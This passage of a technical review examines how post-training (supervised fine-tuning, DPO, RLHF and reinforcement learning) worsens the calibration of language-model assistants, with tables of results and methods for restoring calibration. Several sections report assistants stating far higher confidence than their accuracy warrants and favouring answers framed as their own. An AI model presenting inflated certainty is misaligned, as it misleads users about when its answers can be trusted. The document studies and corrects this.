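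Suppose a model solves the same school math problem 50 times. It gets the correct answer, 72, in 30 attempts and many different wrong answers in the other 20. The most common answer is right, but the model's confidence in it, measured by its share of the attempts, is only 60%. If this happens on most problems, the model's most common answers are right nearly 100% of the time while its average confidence is far lower. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this pattern in the base models on GSM8K.

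The theory explains why training doesn't correct this. To raise its confidence in 72, the model would have to give more probability to lines of reasoning that lead to 72 from the first token onward, but at that point it can't yet predict that most of its attempts will end there. The abstract of the version that Nakkiran and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, makes this ability to predict the answer in advance central to its explanation. Reasoning is useful because it leads to answers the model couldn't have given at once, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration on those answers.

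When they reasoned, the instruction-tuned models were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. So models can be underconfident or overconfident after reasoning, depending on both the model and the difficulty of the problems.

A reasoning model can still be roughly calibrated, as OpenAI's o1-preview was on SimpleQA by a similar measure. Reasoning probably changes the answer less often on factual questions than on math problems, since it can't recover a date the model never learned. Nakkiran and colleagues didn't test reasoning on their two factual benchmarks, so their results can't confirm this.

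### Three versions of Mistral 7B

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one lineage to separate the effects of the post-training steps: the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1, a model from the open Zephyr project that had gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and a model that had gone through SFT followed by DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated.

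The theory predicts this. SFT uses the same cross-entropy loss as pre-training, which penalizes overconfidence. DPO instead rewards the model for raising the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. If people prefer one answer in 60% of comparisons, DPO does not train the model to give that answer a 60% probability when it responds to a question.

The prediction for SFT is uncertain. The theory predicts that a fine-tuned model will be calibrated on data like its fine-tuning examples, but the test data may be different. Developers also often train on a small set of examples several times, as with the image classifiers. The comparison covers only one small model, and other experiments on open models give conflicting results about whether SFT harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues blamed "RL instruction-tuning" for broken calibration in their November 2025 abstract,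 but they blamed instruction-tuning procedures in general in their ICLR abstract.

### Why size made no difference

Among base models that answered directly, Nakkiran and colleagues found no relationship between calibration and capability. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because many developers don't publish how they trained their models. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were very well calibrated. Anthropic, by contrast, had found in 2022 that larger base models were better calibrated.

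The difference may come from what the two studies measured. Anthropic read the probabilities of lettered options, so a model had to match the answer to which it gave the highest probability with the right letter. Small models often can't do this reliably, and even Meta's OPT did it poorly. Sampling free-text answers and grouping them by meaning doesn't require this step. Larger models may have done better in Anthropic's tests partly because they had learned to match answers to letters.

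Weak models can also look calibrated more easily on open questions than on multiple-choice ones. On a four-option question, the top answer always has a probability of at least 25%, so a model that knows nothing is calibrated only if it spreads its probability almost evenly. On SimpleQA, a small model can spread its guesses over dozens of names, so its confidence is a few percent and its accuracy is close to that.

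The models also differ, since small models from 2024 and 2025 were usually trained on far more text than Anthropic's were. Scoring the same models both ways would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measure, but Nakkiran and colleagues left out multiple-choice tests because earlier studies had already covered them.

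## Which part of post-training does the damage: open-model experiments, 2023–2026

If pre-training calibrates a model because of the loss it minimizes, then instruction tuning, which uses the same loss, should do little harm to calibration, and preference training should do more. The three Mistral models that Nakkiran and colleagues compared fit this prediction. Results from other groups that measured open models before and after post-training fit it less well. These groups all found that the assistants were overconfident, but one attributed this to instruction tuning and another found that every stage made calibration worse.

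### LLaMA-7B through instruction tuning and RLHF

In 2023 Zhu and colleagues tracked calibration through pre-training and post-training. Besides MMLU, they tested how well a model predicts the next token at a random point in ordinary text, and the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage. These two tests resemble pre-training, so weak exam skills don't lower a base model's results on them.

On ordinary text, every Pythia model from 70 million to 12 billion parameters had an ECE below 0.1. The 1.4-billion-parameter model reached a low ECE very early in pre-training and kept it as its accuracy rose. A model that has learned little can therefore be calibrated, which is consistent with the theory of proper losses. Size and longer training made more difference on the Wikipedia names. On MMLU, all the models scored close to chance, and the larger ones had a lower ECE and gave lower confidences.

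For post-training, Zhu and colleagues switched to LLaMA-7B and fine-tuned it separately on two instruction datasets, using the same number of examples from each. An OpenAI model had generated the first, Alpaca, from 175 human-written tasks. Volunteers had written the conversations in the second, OpenAssistant. Ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca damaged calibration the most. After one epoch (one pass through the data), the OpenAssistant model was slightly better calibrated on MMLU than LLaMA-7B, but it quickly got worse over the next two. They suspect that variety in the data matters, because Alpaca's responses cluster around a few kinds of content.

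Calibration held up much better with LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen. Additional epochs then often raised ECE by only about 0.001.

Finally, Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF on the Alpaca-tuned model, with GPT-4 instead of people ranking the responses. Three epochs caused no significant further loss of calibration, and they concluded that RLHF might do no additional harm to a model that has already been instruction-tuned. This is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless, because they used LoRA for the RLHF run, and LoRA had also limited the damage from instruction tuning. The starting model was also already overconfident, so it had less calibration to lose.

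### Certainty about the format and certainty about the answer

*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama and Llama 2 base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with two families of assistants built on them, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. Averaged over seven multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, every assistant had a higher ECE than its base model. The larger assistants were not clearly more accurate than their base models, but they were still less well calibrated.

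The base models' calibration depended heavily on the prompt. Without solved examples, they were underconfident on MMLU when the answer was supposed to be a bare letter, because they gave much of their probability to replies that didn't start with a letter at all. He and colleagues therefore split the probability of an answer into two parts:

$$P(\text{B} \mid \text{question}) = P(\text{letter format} \mid \text{question}) \times P(\text{B} \mid \text{question, letter format})$$

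Suppose a base model has a 30% chance of starting its reply with a letter, and would choose B 60% of the time if it did. The token probability of "B" is then 18%, although the model's confidence in B is better described as 60%. Including five solved examples in the prompt leads the model to answer with a letter and leaves the 60% mostly unchanged. Starting the answer with an opening parenthesis has a similar effect.

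The assistants already gave most of their probability to answer letters, so solved examples hardly changed their calibration. They were overconfident with or without examples, which means post-training had also changed the second factor. He et al. found that average confidence in 7-billion-parameter models rose after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training, whether or not accuracy rose.

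They then ran an experiment that separates the two factors. They fine-tuned three copies of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to judge whether two questions from Quora were duplicates, answering with a lettered option. The loss included only the opening parenthesis for one copy, only the letter for another, and both for the third. On MMLU without solved examples, the copy trained only on the parenthesis was about as accurate and as well calibrated as the base model with five examples. The other two were overconfident.

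The experiment by He et al. is the clearest evidence that supervised fine-tuning can cause overconfidence by itself, with the same cross-entropy loss as pre-training. Cross-entropy is a proper loss, so it encourages calibration on the training data. A tuned model can probably judge whether most pairs of questions are duplicates, so high confidence suits that task. On MMLU, where a Llama model of this size makes far more mistakes, the same confidence is too high. He et al. used LoRA, so LoRA doesn't always prevent the damage.

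The experiment depended on having the format in one token and the answer in the next. He et al. acknowledge that nobody knows how to separate format from answer in an ordinary reply, so they offer the experiment as a proof of concept.

### Why preference training could cause overconfidence

One explanation for the overconfidence is the reward model used in RLHF. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng and colleagues, 2025), which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite, found that these reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. A language model trained to score well therefore learns to be confident. This explains confident wording better than it explains the probability of an answer letter, because a reward model scores the text of a response without information about how probable that text was. It also can't explain overconfidence after DPO,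 which has no separate reward model, unless the people or programs that ranked the responses had the same bias.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, instead point to "preference collapse", in which a model favors the preferred response more strongly than people do. If *y*₁ and *y*₂ are two responses and π is the probability the model gives to each, collapse means that

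$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_1) + \pi(y_2)} > P(\text{people prefer } y_1 \text{ to } y_2).$$

The DPO loss itself shows how this can happen. DPO compares the model with a frozen copy from before preference training, π₀, and measures how far training has shifted the odds between the two responses:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_1)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_0(y_2)}.$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) treats σ(βΔ) as the probability that people prefer response *y*₁ to response *y*₂. Here Δ is how much training has raised the model's log-odds of *y*₁ over *y*₂, σ converts log-odds into a probability, and β is a constant, commonly 0.1. Suppose the two responses start out equally likely and 60% of people prefer *y*₁. The best fit is then Δ = ln(1.5)/0.1, or about 4.05, which makes *y*₁ about 58 times as likely as *y*₂. A model that fits the preferences perfectly therefore turns a 60% preference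 into a 98% probability of choosing *y*₁ over *y*₂. RLHF has the same solution when its penalty for drifting from the starting model is equally weak, and Bai and colleagues used a very small penalty.

Real preference data usually makes this worse. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, point out that when a pair appears with only one label, the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta),$$

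which is negative for every finite Δ. Training can always reduce the loss by widening the gap between the two responses, although the pressure fades as the gap grows.

None of this proves that the sharpening spreads from pairs of responses to the answer letters on multiple-choice exams, or to facts that the preference data never mentioned. Xiao, Hou and colleagues argue that it does, and found ECEs between 0.14 and 0.20 in four open assistants on a mixture of multiple-choice tests. They call poor calibration after preference training universal, but they chose these four models for their poor calibration and left out Meta's own Llama 3.1 assistant partly because it was decently calibrated in their tests. They also list Vicuna as an RLHF model, although its developers describe only supervised fine-tuning on shared ChatGPT conversations. Vicuna's ECE of 0.14 is therefore better evidence that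 supervised fine-tuning harms calibration than that preference collapse does.

### Why supervised fine-tuning could cause it

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, offer an explanation for supervised fine-tuning. They regard the instruction data as one kind of data and the test questions as another, and borrow a theorem that limits how badly calibrated a model can be on the second kind. The limit contains a term of the form

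$$\frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}},$$

where *d* is the number of features the model uses to represent its input and σ_min measures how varied they are. If some features nearly duplicate others, σ_min is close to zero and the limit becomes very loose. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning makes a model's features less varied, so Huang, Lu and Zeng conclude that this is why it harms calibration.

The argument has a gap, because a looser upper limit permits a larger error but doesn't cause one. The theorem also makes assumptions about how the features are distributed that nobody has checked for these models, and the explanation relies on earlier studies for evidence of the loss of variety. The explanation may still be right, and it would explain why LoRA helps, since LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, and why varied instructions do less harm than repetitive ones.

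A simpler explanation is that a model trained for several passes over a small dataset can lower its loss by becoming nearly certain of responses it has already seen, as image classifiers did with their training labels.

### Six pairs of models on MMLU

Newer models went through much longer and more complicated post-training than LLaMA-7B. In 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six pairs of base models and assistants on MMLU without solved examples. They gave each assistant the questions twice, once as the same plain text the base model received and once inside its chat template. Comparing the assistant's plain-text results with the base model's shows the effect of the changed weights, and the chat-template results add the effect of the template.

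| Model | Base ECE | Assistant ECE, plain text | Assistant ECE, chat template | Assistant error rate, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |
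| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 0.271 |

The changed weights account for about five sixths of the average increase. The assistants in their chat templates were far more overconfident than the base models, even though their accuracy was higher (73% compared with 68%).

The reported ECEs evidently cover only each model's top answer, although their method section describes an ECE over all four options. The small Gemma assistant was right 58% of the time and has a reported ECE of 0.421. A completely certain model with the same accuracy would have an ECE of only about 0.21 over all four options. Over top answers alone, its ECE would equal its error rate of 0.419, which almost exactly matches the reported figure.

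Dividing the ECE by the error rate also gives a fairer comparison of large and small models. The large assistants have lower ECEs than the small ones in all three families, but they also make fewer mistakes to be overconfident about. The ECE is about 54% and 53% of the error rate for the two Llama assistants, 89% and 82% for the Qwen ones, and roughly 100% and 96% for the Gemma ones. These shares differ much more between families than between sizes within a family. This suggests that the developer's choices matter more than the number of parameters, though six pairs are too few to be sure, and the developers haven't published enough about their training to show which choices matter.

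### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models directly for their confidence. For the assistants in their chat templates, the average ECE was 0.61 for stated percentages, 0.50 for phrases such as "somewhat high" and 0.29 for P(True), all worse than the 0.22 for token probability. This doesn't directly contradict Tian and colleagues' more favorable result, because they compared stated confidence with agreement among samples, and the models here had to judge all four options instead of only their own answer.

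Post-training also made these signals worse. The base models had an average ECE of 0.10 by P(True) and 0.39 by stated percentage, so their stated percentages were already poorly calibrated, as readers of dynomight's post had expected.

The researchers then tested whether an assistant assigns higher confidence to an answer when the conversation presents it as the assistant's own. They put the same answer in either the assistant's earlier turn or the user's message, then measured the assistant's confidence in it. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 16 percentage points as measured by P(True), 18 by stated percentage and 27 by phrase. Expected calibration error (ECE) was also higher, by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. The effect also appeared on school mathematics and free-text questions. In OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the increase in confidence ranged from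 8 points by P(True) to 22 by phrase.

This is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with their users, which would raise confidence in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence for it. That would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but on MMLU the researchers placed all four options in the assistant's turn, including ones the model would never have picked. The four confidences should add up to 100%, but they totaled between about 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn and between 135% and 243% in the user's, depending on how the researchers asked.

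The version of the question that asked for a percentage also changed "the answer" to "your answer", which may account for some of the difference there. The researchers ran the experiment only on assistants, so it can't show that post-training created the effect.

### Confident errors on 22,267 factual questions

Huang and colleagues tested free-text answers instead of letters. They gave five pairs of base models and assistants 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. The models always chose the most probable next token, and a program checked whether the answer matched an accepted name. The researchers focused mainly on errors made with at least 95% confidence, because a user who checks only uncertain answers would miss them.

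In the table below, the last two columns are the share of right answers among all those with at least 95% confidence, calculated from the published counts:

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, assistant | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, assistant | Confident answers right, base | Confident answers right, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 97 | 1,366 | 96% | 75% |
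| Qwen3 8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 50 | 1,768 | 97% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 38 | 596 | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 56 | 560 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 104 | 2,061 | 96% | 77% |

Confident errors multiplied by 10 to 35, as Huang and colleagues emphasize, but this increase combines two changes. The Llama assistant gave 3.9 times as many confident answers as its base model, and those answers were 4.1 times as likely to be wrong, so it made about 16 times as many confident errors. The last two columns are more useful for deciding whether to trust a confident answer. In the base models, confident answers were almost always right, while in three of the assistants about a quarter were wrong.

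Two annotators checked 500 of the assistants' confident errors and judged 493 to be clear factual mistakes rather than failures of the matching program.

The exact figures still call for caution, because confidence here is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which corrects for length but isn't the probability of the whole answer. A three-token answer with 95% confidence on this measure has a total probability of only 86%.

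A bigger problem is that accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points after post-training in the main results, which raises ECE if confidence stays the same. The base models also saw two solved examples in their prompts, while the assistants received only an instruction. If the Llama assistant was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 72%, compared with an accuracy of 45.6%. That confidence would still be about 16 points above the base model's accuracy of 55.3%, so the drop in accuracy explains only part of the increase in ECE.

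The results also contradict each other in places. In a breakdown by dataset, accuracy rises after post-training instead of falling, from 32.1% to 42.8% for Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA. The number of confident errors for the Llama base model is 38 in the main results, 23 in the breakdown and 63 in a third comparison. Huang and colleagues don't explain the differences. Confident errors increase greatly after post-training in all three, but a multiplier calculated from 23, 38 or 63 errors can't be precise.

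### How much the chat template contributes

Huang and colleagues also ran three of the assistants without a chat template, giving them only the question followed by "A:". Confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral 7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3 8B, and from 637 to 108 for Llama 3 8B. The corresponding base models made 63, 92 and 18 confident errors, respectively.

They conclude that the changed weights cause most of the overconfidence, but their own counts support this only weakly. Without the template, the increase in confident errors over the base model was 51% as large as with it for Mistral, 34% for Qwen and 15% for Llama. Even without the template, the assistants were much worse than the base models, so the weights clearly matter, but for Qwen and Llama most of the extra confident errors appeared only with the template.

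On MMLU, the template accounted for only about a sixth of the increase in ECE. The answer format probably explains much of this difference. Kim and Kang had found that the surrounding text changes confidence far more for free-text answers than for lettered ones. With lettered answers, the prompt already fixes the form of the answer, so the template has less to change.

### What post-training leaves intact

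Overconfident assistants can still have the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Mistral models, using equal numbers of confident right answers and confident errors. Three quarters of the way through the network, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.781 for the model they list as the base and 0.786 for one that had gone through ten epochs of DPO, even though the DPO had made the outputs much more extreme.

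They also looked for where in the network the overconfidence arises by converting the activity at each layer into token probabilities. The top token's lead over the runner-up stayed near zero until about the last 15% of the layers, then grew quickly. But the same happened for confident right answers and in the base model, because the researchers had selected only answers that ended with high confidence. The pattern shows where a Mistral model settles on an answer, but reveals little about what post-training changed.

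### Instruction tuning or preference training

The most detailed evidence on the separate stages comes from Tülu 3, an openly documented version of Llama 3.1 8B from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers released checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after a final round of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. Huang and colleagues tested all three checkpoints and the base model on the same factual questions. The answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so length can't explain the differences between stages.

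| Stage | Confident errors | Confident answers that were right | Spread of the first token (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 96% | 3.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 92% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 621 | 88% | 2.15 |
| Reinforcement learning | 852 | 87% | 1.94 |

Every stage made the model more confident and its confident answers less reliable. Whether supervised fine-tuning or DPO looks worst depends on how the errors are counted. Supervised fine-tuning multiplied the number of confident errors by 4.1, compared with 2.4 for DPO and 1.4 for reinforcement learning. But DPO added the most confident errors, 363, compared with 195 for supervised fine-tuning and 231 for reinforcement learning. The share of confident answers that were right fell by about four percentage points in each of the first two stages.

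Huang and colleagues also tested the Zephyr models, the family in which Nakkiran and colleagues had found that DPO harmed calibration and supervised fine-tuning did little damage. Confident errors fell from 186 in the Mistral base model to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. The initial drop may reflect longer answers rather than greater caution. The fine-tuned model answered in sentences of about 11 tokens instead of names of about three, and ordinary words such as "official" have several plausible alternatives, which lowers the average token probability. When the threshold for a confident error was 80% instead of 95%, the fine-tuned model made more confident errors than the base model (1,473 versus 1,341).

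Huang and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning really sharpened this model, because the entropy of its first token fell by 37%. That isn't strong evidence of overconfidence, since a model that has learned to begin its replies with "The" has a more predictable first token even if it is as unsure of the answer as before. This is the confusion of format and answer that He and colleagues described. Sampled confidence avoids the problem by grouping answers with the same meaning, so Nakkiran and colleagues' result is the better guide for these models. On either measure, DPO damaged them far more than supervised fine-tuning did.

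The conflict with Zhu and colleagues' findings remains, probably in part because the instruction data differed. Zhu and colleagues trained on a small dataset for three epochs, and calibration got worse in nearly every epoch, whereas Zephyr's developers used about 200,000 conversations for supervised fine-tuning. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because Zhu and colleagues also ran RLHF for three epochs without significant further harm to calibration.

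Repeated epochs of DPO did cause harm. Huang and colleagues applied DPO to a Mistral assistant that already made 1,615 confident errors. It made 1,630 after one epoch and 2,409 after eight, while its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. One epoch of preference training therefore had little effect on a model that was already overconfident, which may also explain why RLHF did so little to Zhu and colleagues' Alpaca model. Anthropic's 2022 models went through RLHF without an instruction-tuning stage and came out badly calibrated, so preference training can harm calibration when it comes first.

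The data also matters. Huang, Lu and Zeng fine-tuned three base models on three sets of instructions, with no preference training afterward, and measured these ECEs on MMLU with five solved examples:

| Base model | Alpaca | Tülu 3 mixture | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.134 | 0.096 | 0.071 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 | 0.050 | 0.038 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 | 0.341 | 0.353 |

For Mistral and Llama, Alpaca gave the worst calibration, as Zhu and colleagues had found. Accuracy hardly changed from one dataset to another, so it can't explain the differences in calibration. OpenHermes gave the lowest ECEs even though it also consists mostly of synthetic text, generated by GPT-4, so synthetic data is not harmful in itself. The narrow range of Alpaca's tasks is a more likely cause, but the datasets also differ in size and quality, and this comparison doesn't separate those effects.

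Gemma 2 2B had an ECE of about 0.34 on MMLU after supervised fine-tuning, regardless of the dataset used. Supervised fine-tuning alone can therefore leave a model nearly calibrated, as with Llama 3 on OpenHermes, or extremely overconfident. The base model seems to matter as much as the instruction data.

There is less evidence about reinforcement learning with checkable rewards than about any other stage, because only one lineage in these studies, Tülu 3, isolates it. Its developers used that stage mainly for mathematics and for following precise instructions, yet confident errors on questions about people and places rose by 37%. Rewarding right answers encourages a model to commit to its best guess, and here the effect evidently spread to subjects the training hadn't covered.

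## Recovering calibration after post-training, 2025–2026

Post-training could damage calibration in two ways. It could make a model's probabilities too extreme, which dividing the logits by a single number would fix, as Anthropic largely did in 2022 with *T* = 2.5. It could also erase the difference in confidence between answers likely to be right and answers likely to be wrong, which no rescaling can restore. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried to restore calibration in open assistants. They mainly wanted better confidence scores, but their before-and-after figures also help show how much had been lost.

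### Fitting a temperature without an answer key

Ordinary temperature scaling needs questions with known answers, which are expensive to collect in fields such as medicine. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the base model in place of an answer key. Their method, DACA (disagreement-aware confidence alignment), takes multiple-choice questions without answers and records the probabilities *p* that the base model gives to the options. It then looks for the temperature that brings the assistant's probabilities *q* as close as possible to *p*, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

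$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Fitting the assistant's temperature to match the base model on every question makes the assistant underconfident, because the two models sometimes choose different answers. For example, the base model might give option A 10% and option B 70%, while the assistant chooses A. Temperature scaling never changes the top answer, and the top answer of four always has at least 25%, so the assistant can't match the base model's 10%. If the assistant gives B, C and D equal probabilities, the closest match is 25% for every option, which requires an infinite temperature. Questions like this raise the fitted temperature, which lowers the assistant's confidence on all the others.

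The base model's confidence is also an estimate of whether its own answer is correct, and the assistant may give a different answer. Suppose the models disagree on 30% of questions, and on those the base model is right 30% of the time and the assistant 50%. An assistant that copied the confidence of a perfectly calibrated base model would be underconfident by 20 percentage points on those questions and by 6 points overall.

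DACA therefore fits the temperature only on questions where the models agree, which probably introduces a smaller bias of its own. An answer that both models give is more likely to be right than the base model's confidence alone suggests, so the fitted temperature should be a little too high for these questions. Applying the same temperature to questions where the models disagree should partly offset this, because the assistant is right less often on them.

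Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of MMLU's 57 subjects and averaged the resulting ECEs:

| Assistant | Untreated | DACA | Temperature fitted with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

DACA did about as well as fitting with known answers, but the comparison favors DACA because MMLU has few validation questions in each subject to fit on. The remaining errors of 0.08 or 0.09 also overstate the miscalibration, because a typical subject has only a few hundred test questions, and with so few, chance alone can produce an ECE of several hundredths.

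The reference can also be a base model unrelated to the assistant. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, Luo and colleagues reduced the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 0.212 to 0.070 using the base version of Google's Gemma 3 12B, and to about 0.08 using two other small base models. None of these models could contain whatever GPT-4o had lost in post-training, so they evidently supplied only a rough idea of how hard the questions were, which was enough to choose a single number.

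The same study offers some of the best evidence that preference training mainly changes scale. Luo and colleagues applied DACA to the three Tülu 3 checkpoints, again on MedMCQA:

| Tülu 3 checkpoint | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.252 | 0.060 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

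DPO made the Brier score much worse, but after rescaling, the three checkpoints had nearly equal scores. Since the Brier score also reflects discrimination, DPO and reinforcement learning apparently did little harm here beyond sharpening the probabilities. The table has no row for the base model, so it can't show whether supervised fine-tuning had already removed some information.

### Using the questions where the models disagree

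Leaving out questions on which the assistant and its base model disagree discards a lot of data. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, found that the typical assistant disagreed with its base model on 29% of MedMCQA questions and 47% of questions in MathQA, a set of math word problems. As they added disputed questions back into the fit, calibration improved until about half were included, then got worse.

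SupportCal instead gives each disputed question a weight. It divides the base model's probability for the assistant's answer by its probability for its own top answer, then multiplies the result by the average of the same ratio in a few other base models. If the base model gives its top answer 40% and the assistant's answer 36%, the ratio is 0.9. If the average ratio in the other models is 0.8, the question counts 0.72 times as much as an undisputed one. If the base model gives its top answer 85% and the assistant's answer 5%, the question gets almost no weight.

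The paper also derives exactly when the best temperature is finite. For a single question with *k* options and assistant logits *z*, the condition is

$$\sum_i p_i z_i > \frac{1}{k}\sum_i z_i.$$

A finite temperature can fit best even when the base model gives the assistant's answer less than an even share of the probability, contrary to a claim in the DACA paper. Suppose the assistant's logits for four options are 3, 2.9, 0 and 0, and the base model's probabilities are 0.20, 0.78, 0.01 and 0.01. The base model gives the assistant's answer, the first option, less than 25%. But the average of the logits weighted by the base model's probabilities is 2.86, which exceeds their unweighted average of 1.48, so a finite temperature fits best. Disagreement between the models is less harmful when the assistant ranks the base model's favorite a close second.

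Across 12 assistants on MedMCQA, the average ECE was 0.319 untreated, 0.067 with DACA and 0.051 with SupportCal. Across seven assistants on MathQA, the averages were 0.264, 0.078 and 0.057, respectively. More than half of SupportCal's advantage over DACA on MathQA came from one model, Yi-1.5 9B. On tweet sentiment classification, SupportCal lowered the average only from 0.166 to 0.151, so a base model isn't a good reference for every task.

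A much simpler method, which needs no base model, is to ask each question several times with the options in a different order and average the probabilities. On MathQA this gave an ECE of 0.075, slightly better than DACA, but on MedMCQA the ECE was higher, at 0.180.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, converted the activity at each layer into option probabilities. When Llama 3.1 8B and its post-trained version agreed on an answer, their layers hardly differed, and the post-trained version ended up more confident. When they disagreed, their predictions split sharply at one intermediate layer. On the disputed questions, post-training had therefore changed more than the model's level of confidence, though it may have improved some of those answers.

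Dual-Align also matches how each model's support for its answer is distributed over the layers after the split. It lowered the Llama assistant's ECE from 0.108 to 0.029, compared with 0.078 for DACA and 0.015 for a temperature fitted with known answers. Dual-Align still outputs a single temperature, so most of the gap between DACA and the fitted temperature came from DACA's choice of temperature rather than the need for a more complicated correction.

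### Letting the base model score free-text answers

Matching option probabilities works only when there is a fixed list of options. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to free-text answers. In the simpler of its two methods, the assistant writes an answer and the base model reads the question and that answer. The confidence score is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens.

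Running a second model takes extra time and memory, so Tan and colleagues also trained a projection, a linear map that takes the assistant's final internal state at each token and estimates the state the base model would have had. The base model's output layer then turns this estimate into probabilities. Training the projection requires questions but not their correct answers, and using it doesn't change the assistant's text.

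These are ECEs averaged over assistants from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Olmo 2 families, with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Questions | Untreated | Base model scores the answer | Projection | Temperature fitted with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| WebQuestions | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Natural Questions | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| SQuAD | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

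With MMLU included, scoring with the base model cut the average ECE by 55.7%, and the projection cut it by 49.8%. Confidences on Natural Questions and SQuAD were still badly inflated. One likely reason is that they were averaged over tokens. If the base model gives the first token of a wrong name a probability of 20% and the next two tokens 95% each, the average is 70%, but the probability of the whole name is 18%.

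Tan and colleagues conclude that post-training doesn't entirely destroy calibration information, since a linear map can recover it. Their argument is sound within its limits, because the map uses only the assistant's internal state. The temperature fitted with known answers provides simpler evidence. On TriviaQA, it gave the assistants' own confidences Brier scores within about 0.006 of the base models' scores. The assistants' confidences evidently still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the base models' did.

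A correction that uses the base model transfers better to other question sets than a fitted temperature does. When Tan and colleagues fitted a temperature for the Llama assistant on one set of factual questions and applied it to another, ECE was 0.089 higher on average than when they used the same set for both. A projection trained on one set worked equally well on the others.

### Why reasoning models are different

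All these results come from assistants that answer more or less directly. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tried using the base model's confidence for five Qwen3 reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each base model scored either the whole response, including the reasoning, or only the final answer, without the reasoning. The paper compared both scores with the agreement among 100 sampled responses, on two sets of math problems and three sets of factual or science questions.

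The table shows the range over the five models, each averaged over the five tests. The calibration error is the root-mean-square version:

| Confidence signal | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Base model scores the final answer | 0.41–0.66 | 0.46–0.51 |
| Base model scores the whole response | 0.22–0.33 | 0.34–0.43 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.08–0.14 | 0.81–0.85 |

The base models tended to give wrong answers higher confidence than right ones. Their confidences therefore ranked answers worse than chance, and temperature scaling cannot correct this.

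The scores for final answers failed, as the theory of semantic calibration would predict, because a base model can't identify the correct answer to a problem without first working through the steps. The Qwen3 models got 91% of the school math problems in GSM8K right, yet the calibration error of these scores was 0.81. Overconfidence can't produce an error that large when only 9% of the answers are wrong, so the base models must have given the correct answers very little probability.

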